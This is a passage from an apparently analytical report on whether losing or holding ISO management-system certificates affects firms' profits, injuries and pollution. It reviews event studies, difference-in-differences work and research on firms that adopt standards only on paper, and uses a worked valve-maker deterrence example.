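L, the total that a firm would lose through revocation, is about as hard to observe as r. Researchers have mostly looked for it in company accounts, where a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead badly. Cândido, Coelho and Peixinho (2016), in *The Financial Impact of a Withdrawn ISO 9001 Certificate*, studied Portuguese firms that lost ISO 9001 certification in 2008. Their median sales growth fell from 7.7% in 2007 to −6.6% in 2009. More than half of that fall would probably have happened anyway because of the financial crisis, since median sales growth across all the Portuguese companies in the same database fell from 5.2% to −3.3% over the same period.

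### How an accounting event study works

An event study estimates how a firm would have done without the event and treats the difference between that estimate and the firm's actual results as the event's effect. The accounting version uses annual accounts. Cândido and colleagues mainly measured return on assets (ROA), a year's operating profit divided by the value of the firm's assets. They also looked at return on sales, which is operating profit divided by sales, and at sales growth, where a loss of customers should show up first.

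For each firm that lost its certificate, they searched AMADEUS, a database of European company accounts, for similar companies. A match had to have had between 70% and 130% of the firm's assets in 2006, and an ROA within a tenth of the firm's. Some firms had a single match and one had 583. Where there were several, the researchers used their median. They then calculated:

expected ROA = the firm's ROA in a base year + the change in its matches' median ROA since then

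abnormal ROA = actual ROA − expected ROA

Suppose the valve maker lost its certificate in 2008, and its ROA fell from 5% in 2007 to 2.5% in 2009. Over the same period, its matched firms' ROA fell two points, from 5.2% to 3.2%. The valve maker's expected ROA for 2009 is therefore 3%, and its abnormal ROA is −0.5 points. The recession accounts for the other two points of its decline.

Matching on past profit matters because very good and very bad years tend not to last. A firm that had a terrible 2006 will probably improve whatever happens to its certificate, and comparing it with average companies would wrongly attribute the improvement to what happened to the certificate. The method comes from Barber and Lyon (1996), who tried several ways of predicting a firm's results. They concluded that only comparing changes in results, with firms matched on both size and past performance, gave reliable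 tests in every situation they considered.

The last step is to check whether the abnormal results differ from zero by more than chance would explain. Small firms have extreme years that distort an average, so Cândido and colleagues relied mainly on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the abnormal results by size and checks whether the gains and shortfalls balance, so the most extreme result counts only as the top rank, however large it is.

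### What happened to 143 Portuguese firms

The final sample had 143 firms, nearly half of them manufacturers. The median firm had 32 employees and €2.8m in assets before it lost its certificate. The table gives the median abnormal change since 2008 in percentage points, with the p-value in brackets.

| Change from 2008 to | Return on assets | Return on sales | Sales growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | +0.2 (0.78) | −0.1 (0.61) | −2.7 (0.06) |
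| 2010 | +0.3 (0.38) | +0.3 (0.80) | −1.1 (0.85) |
| 2011 | +0.4 (0.73) | +0.9 (0.81) | +0.7 (0.96) |

The only hint of harm is the weaker sales growth in 2009. If it is real, the effect would last, because a firm that misses 2.7 points of growth in one year and then grows normally still has lower sales afterwards. But only one of the 21 Wilcoxon tests in the main analysis, counting those with 2007 as the base year, had a p-value below 0.10, and chance alone would produce about two. When firms were matched by industry and ROA instead, the shortfall shrank to 2.1 points and its p-value rose to 0.15.

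They also followed 67 of the firms for five years after the loss. Of the 198 tests on this smaller group, 22 had p-values below 0.10, which is again about what chance would produce.

Cândido and colleagues concluded that losing ISO 9001 certification has no significant effect on financial performance, perhaps because firms keep the useful practices they absorbed while certified. That explanation fits the firms that told other researchers they had kept some or all of their certified practices. But a result that isn't significant doesn't rule out a sizeable loss. The average changes and their p-values imply that the data are compatible with an average fall in return on assets of up to about two percentage points by 2011. The median firm had earned only 4.2% on its assets in 2007, so although the study makes a collapse unlikely for the typical firm, it cannot rule out that these firms lost almost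 half their profit.

The more serious gap is that the sample excludes firms that closed during the study period. The researchers started with 318 firms and dropped 173 because their accounts were incomplete. A firm that closed in 2009 would have had no accounts for 2010 or 2011, so it could not have stayed in the sample. The matched firms also needed accounts for all three years. The study therefore compares only surviving firms, and would have missed any that closed because they lost the certificate.

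### Why closures don't settle it

Alič's Slovenian survey, covering 2009 to 2012, did count closures and found the rate of up to 45% mentioned earlier. According to Cândido and colleagues, most of the organisations also had worse financial results after losing ISO 9001. Alič suggested several ways the loss could do harm: without outside audits a firm feels less pressure to follow its own procedures, managers lose interest in quality, and customers think less of the firm.

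Those effects are plausible, but the survey followed only organisations that had lost certificates, and nearly half of them could have closed even if the loss did no harm. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 certified firms, 100 are close to failure. Over the next four years, 60 of those 100 will close, as will 45 of the 900 healthy firms, whether or not they keep their certificates. If 50 of the failing firms drop ISO 9001 to save money but only 20 of the healthy ones do, about 31 of the 70 firms that dropped it will close (44%), compared with 74 of the 930 that kept it (8%). The rates differ only because failing firms were more likely to give up the certificate.

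Alič similarly concluded that a cancelled certificate may be an early visible sign of trouble in the business. It would then be useful to a supplier deciding whether to extend credit, but we would learn nothing about L from it.

Losing the certificate could still have caused some weak firms to close. A struggling manufacturer that also loses a customer who insists on ISO 9001 may fail a year sooner, or fail when it would otherwise have recovered. Testing this would require comparing closures among these firms with closures among similar firms that kept their certificates through the same recession. The Slovenian survey had no such comparison group, and the Portuguese study had one but included no closures.

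Hernández Vivanco and Bernardo Vilamitjana (2023), in *Management systems and productive efficiency along the certification life-cycle*, followed 918 European and Asian firms from 2010 to 2019. They estimated how efficiently each firm turned its inputs into output, compared with the best any firm could manage with the same inputs. In most cases, firms did not become more efficient when they lost a certificate. Losing ISO 9001 alone made no significant difference, but firms that lost ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 together became less efficient. The double loss might have caused the decline, or firms that abandon two systems at once might already be in deeper trouble, as in the invented example.

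Firms that gave up OHSAS 18001, the old workplace safety standard, became more efficient on average. This is a problem for the idea that fear of losing a safety certificate will keep workers safe. If the gain came from spending less on safety, a firm would have a reason to give up the certificate unless its customers or regulators demanded it. But the gain was measured for whole firms, and some of it may have come from cutting paperwork that protected nobody.

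### Getting a certificate back

If losing a certificate costs a firm business, getting it back should return some of that business. Cândido, Coelho and Peixinho (2026), in *Recovering a lost ISO 9001 certification*, tested this with the same kind of event study. From 8,476 Portuguese firms that had held ISO 9001 at some point between 2011 and 2018, they selected the 129 that lost it for one year, regained it the next year and then kept it for three years. They had usable accounts for 101 of these firms.

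The firms' financial performance did not improve significantly after they regained the certificate. From the year before they regained it to two years after, the median abnormal change in ROA was +0.6 points (p = 0.16). Return on sales and sales growth did not change significantly either, and matching by industry produced the same result. Average ROA rose by 1.8 points in the first year after (p = 0.06), but the median fell slightly, so a few firms must account for the rise.

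These firms presumably returned to certification because they expected to benefit, which makes the lack of any gain more surprising. One explanation is that their customers never left. A firm that misses an audit deadline and fixes the problem within months may appear in a yearly register as having lost its certificate, although hardly any customer noticed. Some gaps may even be clerical errors, like those Delfino and colleagues found in the same Portuguese register. Every such firm in the sample of 101 would pull the measured effect towards zero.

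Only about 17% of the Portuguese firms that lose ISO 9001 regain it later. Cândido and colleagues think the lack of financial benefit helps to explain why. That is plausible, but some of the other 83% have closed, and some no longer have a customer who asks for the certificate. They also advise that firms that have lost ISO 9001 are probably better off not trying to regain it, unless their customers or other stakeholders require it. This advice goes further than their data, because the average financial effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

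### Which firms are hurt

That exception may account for most of the cost. Delfino and colleagues asked their 27 Portuguese firms what happened after they lost ISO 9001. Seventeen reported steady or higher production, and 15 reported steady or higher sales. Only two reported lower sales, and two reported lower profits. The questionnaire combined "no change" and "increase" in one answer, so the results don't show how many firms did better without the certificate.

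Exports were the exception, with five firms reporting a fall and only two reporting no change. A foreign buyer who can't easily visit a factory has more use for a certificate than a local buyer who has dealt with the owner for years.

Nine of the 27 firms reported some kind of decline. Their four most common reasons for seeking the certificate were all external. They wanted to show that they could supply high-quality products, gain an advantage in exports, increase their market share and improve their image. Among all 27 firms, improving internal organisation had tied as the most common reason. The firms that declined had apparently sought the certificate mostly for its effect on customers, so they lost most of the benefit when they no longer had it.

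Nine firms is a small sample, and they answered more than two years after the event, following an economic crisis in which exports and staff numbers could have fallen for many other reasons. Firms that had closed could not answer. Still, the pattern makes sense. A firm that used ISO 9001 to reorganise its workshop keeps the improvements after losing the certificate, but a firm that used it to win a contract may lose the contract. One of the 27 counted permission to distribute an international brand among the benefits of its certificate. Its L would have included all its profit from the brand while that arrangement lasted.

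In their second survey, Ferreira and Cândido asked 231 firms that were still certified how well they expected to do without the certificate. According to the summary in Cândido and colleagues' 2026 paper, firms expected to do better without it the more their reasons for leaving were external, such as customers losing interest. Firms that had gained little internally from certification and firms that had gained a lot were both more confident than those in between. Perhaps the first group had little to lose and the second had already made the practices routine, while a firm halfway through improving its processes may still need the yearly audit to keep going.

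These are expectations, and managers who are thinking of dropping a certificate have a motive to believe they will be fine without it. But expectations are the right thing to measure for deterrence, because a manager who wrongly believes that customers will stay isn't afraid of revocation.

### What firms gain from a certificate

Far more researchers have studied what firms gain when they are first certified than what they lose when they lose certification. These gains are a rough upper limit on the cost of a quiet lapse, since a firm can't lose more than the certificate was bringing in. The loss may be smaller, because the firm may keep some of the benefits, such as a better workshop. The limit doesn't apply to revocation, because customers who learn that an auditor has taken a certificate away may trust the firm less than one that was never certified.

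Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005) ran an event study of American firms that gained their first certificate in ISO 9000, an earlier name for the same family of standards. According to Cândido and colleagues, Corbett's team found that return on assets rose one to four percentage points more at these firms than at matched firms over the longer term. The team thought other factors had probably contributed too.

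If the valve maker has $100m in assets, losing four points of ROA would cost it $4m a year, or $20m over five years, which is the figure for L in the original example. If it lost only one point, L would be $5m. If auditors have a 0.5 chance of finding the failing and compliance costs $2m a year, the threat would then work only if the certifier revoked the certificate after more than four in five findings, compared with one in five when L is $20m.

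The gains may also be smaller than that, or not exist. Lo and Yeung (2018) found that certification significantly reduced shareholder value, measured by Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. If they are right, shareholders would lose nothing when such a certificate lapsed. Heras and colleagues (2002) studied firms in the Basque Country and found that profitable firms were more likely to seek certification but did not become more profitable afterwards, which is the selection effect again. Most other studies find gains. Of the 13 longitudinal studies in Cândido and colleagues' 2026 review, eight found benefits that can last for several years, but the estimates range from a negative effect on profit margins to a 48% increase in sales. This wide range suggests that the firms, countries and methods matter at least as much as the certificate.

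Portuguese firms that gained ISO 9001 in 2008 improved their return on sales, but their return on assets (ROA) did not change significantly and their sales grew more slowly than those of matched firms. It is therefore not very surprising that losing the certificate did not lower ROA for Portuguese firms.

### What share prices could add

Share prices would be a better guide to L than three years of accounts, because L includes profits lost in later years and a share price reflects what investors expect from all of those years. In a share-price event study, researchers compare a company's return in the days around an announcement with the return expected from movements in the wider market. If the valve maker were a listed company worth $200m and its shares fell 10% more than expected on the day its certifier revoked the certificate, investors would be estimating L at about $20m.

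The 2016 paper by Cândido and colleagues lists several studies of this kind on firms that gained certificates. Investors in Spain reacted well to the news, and in an American study only smaller firms' shares rose. In another study the reactions were positive but mostly too small to distinguish from chance. McGuire and Dilts (2008) found that investors reacted more strongly to certificates under the 2000 edition of ISO 9001 than to those under the 1994 edition.

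The loss of a certificate is harder to study through share prices. A firm that lets ISO 9001 lapse has no reason to announce it, and a certifier has to tell only those who ask. Without a known date, researchers don't know when to look for a reaction. Cândido and colleagues could not have used share prices for their 101 returning firms anyway, because none of them was publicly traded.

### Why these averages say little about revocation

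A listed company with thousands of staff may have more to lose than the small firms in these samples, because it sells to large buyers that have formal purchasing rules and the press might report the revocation. It may also be better protected, for example by a well-known brand. The Portuguese data can't show which matters more.

The bigger difficulty is that most of the firms probably chose to give up their certificates, and such firms tend to have a low L. The Portuguese accreditation body doesn't record why a firm lost its certificate, so Cândido and colleagues could not identify the firms whose certifiers had revoked theirs.

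Even a disastrous loss for a few firms could barely change the average of such a mixed sample. Suppose certifiers had revoked the certificates of seven of the 143 Portuguese firms, and each had lost ten points of ROA, enough to turn the median firm's profit into a heavy loss. The sample's average would have fallen by about half a point, well within the study's margin of error, and the median would hardly have moved. The valve maker's managers could therefore be right to expect a $20m loss from revocation, even though a study like this would find no significant effect.

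## Do certified firms behave better than uncertified ones?

American workplaces with a certified safety system have fewer injuries than comparable workplaces without one, and American plants with a certified environmental system comply better with pollution law. Studies from Denmark and Mexico are less encouraging. In all three countries, researchers have had to work out how much of the difference between certified and uncertified firms existed before certification.

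If better firms are more likely to seek certificates, certified firms will look better even if certification changed nothing. This is a selection effect. A treatment effect is a change that certification itself causes, whether through fear of revocation or in some other way.

### How researchers separate the two effects

Firms decide whether to apply for safety certificates, whereas ideally researchers would assign them by lottery. The table gives invented figures for injuries per 100 workers per year at valve plants that gain a certificate and at plants that never do.

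| Plants | Year before certification | Three years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Never certified | 5.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

Three years after certification, certified plants have a third fewer injuries than the others, a gap of 1.5. But the gap was already 1.0 before anyone had a certificate. Both groups also improved, perhaps because newer machines are safer. As in the event studies of company accounts, researchers therefore subtract the uncertified plants' change from the certified plants' change, a method called difference-in-differences:

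effect = (−1.0) − (−0.5) = −0.5

Without certification, the certified plants would have had 3.5 injuries per 100 workers instead of 3.0, so certification cut injuries by about 14%.

This calculation works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without certification, so matching matters here as it did for profits. In propensity score matching, researchers estimate each plant's chance of becoming certified from factors such as size, industry and past injuries, then compare certified plants with uncertified ones that had about the same chance.

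Matching can only account for differences recorded in the data. If the valve maker hires a new safety director who buys better machine guards and also applies for a certificate, the researchers will probably credit the certificate with the effect of the guards.

Selection can be useful to buyers. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, borrowed an argument that the economist Michael Spence made about education in 1973. A college diploma can identify productive workers even if college teaches them nothing, provided that college takes more effort or money for less productive workers and that graduates earn enough extra to make college worthwhile for productive workers but not for the others.

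The same could happen with management-system certificates. If good performers can get certified more cheaply, and buyers pay more for certified suppliers, good performers will get certified to stand out. A buyer choosing between two valve makers could then rely on the certificate even if it had never changed how anyone worked, but it would not help a government that wants the worse valve maker to improve.

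### Injuries at work

The simplest studies compare certified and uncertified organisations at one time. *Enhancing OSH Performance* covers 100 organisations and reports that those certified to ISO 45001 had lower injury rates and fewer deaths at work. Like the "three years after" column of the table read on its own, this comparison can't show whether certification made organisations safer or safer organisations were more likely to get certified. The researchers also surveyed 151 people, whose answers supported the result, but opinions can't settle that question either.

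Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) had much better data for *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, their study of OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001. They combined records from some of the world's largest certification bodies, covering 1995 to 2016, with Bureau of Labor Statistics injury figures for individual American workplaces.

One study found that OHSAS 18001 attracted workplaces that had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Using propensity score matching and difference-in-differences, it also estimated that certification reduced the total number of injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases in which the worker had to change jobs or do restricted work by 24%.

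The true effect could be larger or smaller than the measured one. Only some certifiers supplied records, so a few of the "uncertified" workplaces may have held certificates from other certifiers, which would make the measured effect too small. The Bureau's figures also depend on what employers write down. A certified firm might record injuries more carefully than before, which would hide some of its improvement. Or its managers might leave out minor injuries to protect the certificate, in which case the threat of losing it would have changed their behaviour without helping workers.

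A Danish study of the same standard found no improvement after certification. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) used national registers to compare 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 matched uncertified ones between 2010 and 2018. The certified group's risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower than the matched group's two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. The researchers also found no fall in the rate of all reportable accidents.

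The one-point difference doesn't rule out an effect of certification on severe accidents. The 95% confidence interval ran from 24% to 2% lower before certification and from 25% to 3% lower afterwards, so the study could have missed a further fall of about 15%. But it also found no effect on all reportable accidents, which are more common than severe ones, so small numbers are a less convincing explanation for that result.

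The Danish and American studies also counted different things. A strained wrist is easier to leave out of the records than a severe accident, so underreporting could explain part of the fall in the American study. A safety system may also be better at preventing strained wrists than severe accidents. Neither study provides a way to separate these explanations.

Dyreborg and colleagues gave two explanations for the early 14% gap. Safer workplaces may have been more likely to seek certificates (selection), or workplaces may have improved while preparing for certification (a treatment effect too early for a comparison starting on the certification date to detect). Two years is a long time to prepare, so selection probably accounts for much of the gap, but separating the two properly would require accident records from several more years before certification.

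The timing also matters for deterrence, because a firm can't fear losing a certificate it doesn't yet have. If the Danish workplaces improved during their preparations, they did so in the hope of gaining a certificate. The threat of revocation could still have kept them from getting worse again, and they stayed about 15% safer than the others for three years. But they might have stayed safer without any threat if they had always been careful employers.

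Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, asked whether a quality certificate also makes workers safer. They compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with matched companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. The effect was much smaller than the one Viswanathan and colleagues estimated for OHSAS 18001, which isn't surprising because ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard.

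Adopters were also far less likely to go out of business. Among surviving companies, adopters' sales, jobs, payroll and average pay grew faster. Selection that the matching missed may explain part of this, because an owner who expects to close next year won't pay for certification this year. If the companies that closed were the more dangerous ones, the surviving non-adopters would also look safer than the original group of non-adopters, and the injury comparison would understate any reduction in injuries from ISO 9001.

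### Pollution and the law

Researchers disagree about whether environmental management systems help firms regulate themselves (*Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements*, 2020). Some of the most favourable evidence comes from two papers by the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash.

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act to see whether joining ISO 14001 reduced the time a facility spent breaking the rules. They concluded that certified facilities complied better than they would have without joining. The result held when they accounted for each facility's past compliance and for the possibility that compliance itself influenced the decision to join.

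In their second paper, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied emissions at more than 3,000 facilities and found that those certified to ISO 14001 cut their pollution more than the others did. The "weak sword" is the standard's system of monitoring and sanctions. If they are right that it is weak, the certified facilities improved even though p × r, the chance that auditors find a failing and the certifier revokes the certificate over it, was small.

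One explanation is that L, the loss from revocation, was large enough to offset a small p × r. Ford, for example, was requiring its suppliers to get certified, and a car-parts maker with one big customer would take even a small chance of revocation seriously. But Potoski and Prakash interviewed managers at three certified plants, and only one described the certificate as a signal to consumers. Another said that suppliers and vendors had become more aware of the firm's attention to environmental issues, but doubted that most consumers had heard of ISO 14001.

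The regulators they spoke to thought more of it. All nine saw ISO 14001 as a sign of some commitment to the environment, although a Wisconsin official said very few regulators would give a certified facility "an auto pass". Their goodwill probably helped plants that dealt with them often. Setting up and auditing the system could cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, and an official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the average for large facilities at about $1m, so firms presumably expected some return.

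Potoski and Prakash suggested two ways in which ISO 14001 might improve compliance. Outside audits would discourage deliberate violations, because a firm has to meet the standard to stay certified. The management system would reduce violations caused by ignorance, since a plant might not realise, say, that a rule applies to its new boiler until someone has to list its legal obligations. Only the first mechanism involves the threat of losing a certificate, and they had no direct evidence of how ISO 14001 produced its effect.

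The results may also depend on when and where the facilities were certified. ISO launched ISO 14001 in 1996, and only 1,645 American facilities had it in 2001. Firms that joined early may have been more interested in the environment than those that joined later to satisfy a customer. The EPA could also fine American firms whether or not they were certified.

*What Drives Voluntary Eco-Certification in Mexico* covers about 59,000 facilities and estimates that a fine from environmental regulators roughly doubled a plant's likelihood of gaining ISO 14001 certification for the next three years. A simple comparison would therefore make certified plants look worse than uncertified ones even if the standard had helped them.

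Blackman (2011), in *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries*, corrected for this by matching certified plants with similar uncertified ones, using data on more than 80,000 Mexican facilities. Regulators later fined the certified plants just as often as the uncertified ones. These plants had plenty of room to improve, so an effect of certification should have been easier to see than among plants that were already clean.

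Fines are an imperfect measure of conduct, because regulators can only fine the violations they find. Equal numbers of fines could hide an improvement if regulators inspected certified plants more closely, or a decline if they trusted the certificate and visited less often. A fined plant has an obvious reason to want a certificate that reassures regulators and customers, but it may care more about getting the certificate than about running the system. In that case it will clean up only if it expects the certifier to notice.

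### The chemical industry before and after compulsory audits

Responsible Care is the American chemical industry's own environmental and safety programme. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, required its members to follow codes on matters such as pollution prevention. For more than a decade the programme had no compulsory outside audits, but the association made third-party certification mandatory from 2005. Researchers can study what certification added by comparing the programme before and after this change.

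King and Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members improved more slowly than the rest of the industry in the programme's early years. Supporters of self-regulation had expected pressure from fellow members to make good environmental practice a habit, while critics had expected some firms to benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

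Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the sample covered 1,500 chemical companies and that the comparison allowed for plant size and product type (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). Lenox also pointed out that membership cost little and that the programme had no way to enforce its rules. In the formula, both p and r were close to zero, so a member that cared only about money had no reason to spend anything on the codes.

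Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, went further in trying to remove the selection effect. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables, which influence whether a firm joins the programme but don't otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, the features of a firm's other plants might affect its decision to join but not how much this plant emits. If plants whose firms were likely to join for such reasons pollute more, the researchers can attribute the difference to the programme.

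Membership in Responsible Care raised toxicity-weighted pollution at member firms' plants by an estimated 15.9%. Perhaps membership protected firms from criticism, so they felt less need to clean up. But the estimate depends on the quality of the instrument, which uses features of a firm's other plants. If a firm runs all its plants in the same way, those features may also predict pollution at the plant being studied, and some of the selection effect would remain.

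The association redesigned the programme in 2002. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, reported that members worried about the cost during an economic downturn, about another audit, and about whether management systems had ever been shown to improve performance. Most still thought that a management system with third-party certification would deliver better results. If King and Lenox were right that the programme had failed for lack of sanctions, members' results should have improved once outsiders began checking on them.

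Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' emissions with those of other American chemical plants before and after certification became compulsory. They used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, with instrumental variables to deal with selection. On average, third-party certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions.

In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied the same change using 1,136 facilities over the same years. The average effect on the likelihood and severity of accidents was again statistically insignificant. Chemical accidents cost the United States $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, but serious ones are rare at any single plant, so a modest improvement is hard to detect.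 The result on emissions, which plants produce every year, is probably more informative.

Two features of the redesign could have hidden an effect. Members knew from 2002 that certification was coming, so any that cleaned up early would have made part of their improvement in the "before" period. The programme also lost its power over any firm that left the association to avoid the audits. But if the worst polluters left, the remaining members would have looked better on average even without any firm changing its behaviour, which would make the lack of improvement more discouraging.

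An average can also be near zero when some plants improve and others get worse. The 2005 change may have mattered a good deal to a few firms. But a government that required certification across an industry would also care about the average, because it would be paying to audit every firm.

The industry's own figures look better. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that since 2017 members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% and nitrogen oxides by 19%, while greenhouse gas emissions fell 14% relative to output. Hazardous air pollutants rose 2%, although 14% more facilities were reporting them. Nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. Unlike the ISO 45001 comparison, these figures track members over time but leave out non-members. We can't credit any of the 45% cut to Responsible Care without knowing how much other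 American plants cut their sulphur oxide emissions over the same years.

### Was it the threat?

The 20% fall in injuries that Viswanathan and colleagues estimated doesn't show that firms feared losing their certificates. To get a safety certificate, a manufacturer has to write down its procedures, train its staff and let outsiders inspect the plant for hazards. Each of these could prevent injuries even if the certifier couldn't revoke the certificate. Customers might also send more orders to a certified plant, which could then afford better machines.

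The change to Responsible Care comes closest to isolating the effect of the threat. Members already had codes to follow, and the association added outside auditors who could refuse them a certificate. It also introduced a new management system, so the comparison doesn't measure the threat alone. But the new system should have made improvement more likely, and the researchers found none on average. Either the threat was too weak to matter, which the formula predicts if auditors find failings but seldom act on them, or members were already doing as much as they would under any threat.

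The Danish study separates the years when firms were working towards a certificate from the years when they had one to lose. Severe accidents were about equally rare in both periods. This counts against the idea that the threat of losing certification drives further improvement, though the threat could still prevent decline.

Another approach would be to compare certified firms with firms that run the same kind of system without a certificate. King and colleagues stress the difference between the two, because a firm can adopt the practices privately, while certification requires an outside audit. Both groups would have the procedures and the training, but only the certified firms would have a certificate to lose. Selection would again be a problem, since the uncertified firms have chosen to avoid auditors.

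There is better evidence that threats from public inspectors can work. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, concludes that enforcement appears to work more consistently than other measures, though with smaller effects. Inspectors also give advice, so the effect isn't purely deterrence. But unlike certifiers, they can impose penalties without losing a client.

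A more direct test would look at certified firms when the threat changes. Researchers could follow injuries at workplaces whose certifier suddenly became stricter, which raises r, or whose largest customer began to insist on a certificate, which raises L. They could also follow workplaces after their certificates lapsed. If injuries rose again, the yearly audits and the risk of revocation had probably been holding them down. If injuries stayed low, the safer practices had become routine and no longer depended on the threat. The certifiers' records that Viswanathan and colleagues used might allow this, if they include the dates on which certificates ended. The studies so far give a government some reason to think that certification can make workplaces safer, but not that a greater risk of revocation would make them safer still.

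## When do firms adopt a standard only on paper?

A valve maker can hold an ISO 9001 certificate and a complete set of written procedures and still let its gauges drift out of calibration. This is symbolic adoption, in which a firm has the certificate and the paperwork but does not follow the standard in daily work. In substantive adoption, the staff follow the procedures. Most studies of how certification affects injuries and pollution group all certified firms together, so a modest average effect could mean that every firm improved a little, or that a few improved a lot while the rest changed only their paperwork.

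Sociologists use the term decoupling for the gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what its people do. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. Having the expected policies and departments makes a firm look legitimate, which helps it attract money and customers. Following those policies strictly might slow production, so managers keep them on paper and let the work go on as before. This works only while outsiders don't look too closely, so Meyer and Rowan thought organisations would avoid inspection and rely on everyone's good faith.

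A certificate is supposed to make good faith unnecessary, since an auditor visits at least once a year. Many firms manage to decouple anyway.

### How a firm passes an audit it does not live by

Auditors rely heavily on records, which a firm can produce in a hurry. The valve maker agreed to the audit date in advance. A month before, its quality manager rewrites the out-of-date procedures, types up the minutes of a very short management review, reminds the staff where to find the quality policy and sends as many gauges as possible to be calibrated. The auditors check twenty of the four hundred gauges, and nearly all have a recent calibration sticker. After the closing meeting, nobody calibrates anything until the following year. The firm still runs some risk, because an alert auditor may notice that all the stickers carry the same date.

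Suppose this burst of preparation costs $150,000 and lowers p, the chance that auditors find the failing, from 0.5 to 0.1. L is still $20m. The lenient certifier revokes certification after one in twenty findings, and the strict one after one in four. The table shows what each approach would cost the valve maker in a year, including the expected loss from revocation.

| What the valve maker does | Lenient certifier (r = 0.05) | Strict certifier (r = 0.25) |
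|---|---|---|
| Neglects the gauges all year | $0.5m | $2.5m |
| Neglects them, then prepares for the audit | $0.25m | $0.65m |
| Calibrates them all year | $2m | $2m |

Because the firm can prepare for visits, year-round calibration is its cheapest choice only if the certifier revokes after more than nine findings in ten. If the firm couldn't prepare, the strict certifier would make calibration the cheapest choice. Unannounced visits would do more than stricter revocation, because they would bring the chance of a finding, p, back up to 0.5. Revoking after one finding in four would then be enough.

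Olivier Boiral, a management researcher, has described decoupling from the inside in several field studies. His 2003 study of ISO 9000, as summarised by Yin and Schmeidler (2009) in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes*, found three reactions to the standard. "Ceremonial integrators" met its requirements superficially and changed their work as little as possible. Enthusiasts thought it useful and applied it faithfully, while dissidents thought getting certified had been a mistake and resisted it. All three groups agreed that the wish to look good to outsiders had been a strong motive for adopting the standard.

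Boiral (2007) examined whether ISO 14001 was a "rational myth", Meyer and Rowan's idea of a procedure that people accept as the sensible way to reach a goal without checking that it works. Boiral found that firms adopted the standard in four ways. In "ritual" and "decoupled" integration, managers kept existing practices and few employees took part. In "mobilized" and "proactive" integration, employees and production managers applied the standard and environmental practices changed.

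Boiral (2012) compared ISO certificates to university degrees. A student who wants the degree more than the education can cram for a predictable exam and forget the material afterwards. *What Drives Substantive Versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001* (Iatridis and Kesidou, 2018) cites Boiral's paper for its concerns about how predictable and difficult audits are. The owner of a small Greek company, interviewed for the 2018 study, recalled an auditor who admitted to being a burden on the firm. The owner saw no reason to discuss it: "she came, got her money, got my certification."

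### Do symbolic adopters perform worse?

Firms that adopt a standard only on paper seem to do no better than firms without a certificate. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) compared the environmental performance of facilities certified to ISO 14001 with that of uncertified ones. Certified facilities as a whole did not differ significantly from uncertified ones, and neither did those that had implemented the standard poorly. Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes these poor implementers as firms that had not put much time or money into maintaining and updating their systems. Only the facilities that had implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones.

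A buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell good implementers from poor ones. If poor implementers are common, the certificate is a weak sign of good performance even when the standard itself works. It is also unclear how much the standard improves the good implementers' performance, because managers who keep an environmental management system up to date probably cared about pollution before they had one. Comparisons among certified firms therefore have the same selection problem as comparisons between certified and uncertified firms.

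To find out how common half-hearted adoption is, Yin and Schmeidler sent an online survey to 3,196 American holders of ISO 14001 certificates between July 2005 and August 2006. They received 421 responses, 356 of them usable, covering 492 facilities. Respondents rated how far they had built the standard into daily operations, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a very large extent). About 40% of facilities scored 4 or more. About 32% reported a medium extent or less, including almost 11% that reported little or no effort.

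The true share of symbolic adopters was probably higher. The environmental managers who answered the survey had a motive to speak well of systems they ran. Only about one in eight certificate holders replied, and managers with neglected systems had good reason not to.

Facilities that had integrated the standard more fully reported more improvement in environmental performance. After allowing for size, industry and years since certification, Yin and Schmeidler found that one extra point on the integration scale went with about 0.2 points more on a five-point improvement scale. Clear performance goals and careful tracking of progress had a stronger link to improvement, at about 0.3 points for each extra point.

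Since the same manager usually rated both the effort and the results, anyone who liked the system would tend to score both highly. Yin and Schmeidler ran a statistical check for this bias and found no sign that it was serious. They had also hoped to use official data on toxic emissions, but most respondents left out the identification number needed to link those data to their survey answers. The survey shows that managers who take the standard seriously believe it works, which is weaker evidence than Aravind and Christmann's comparison with uncertified facilities.

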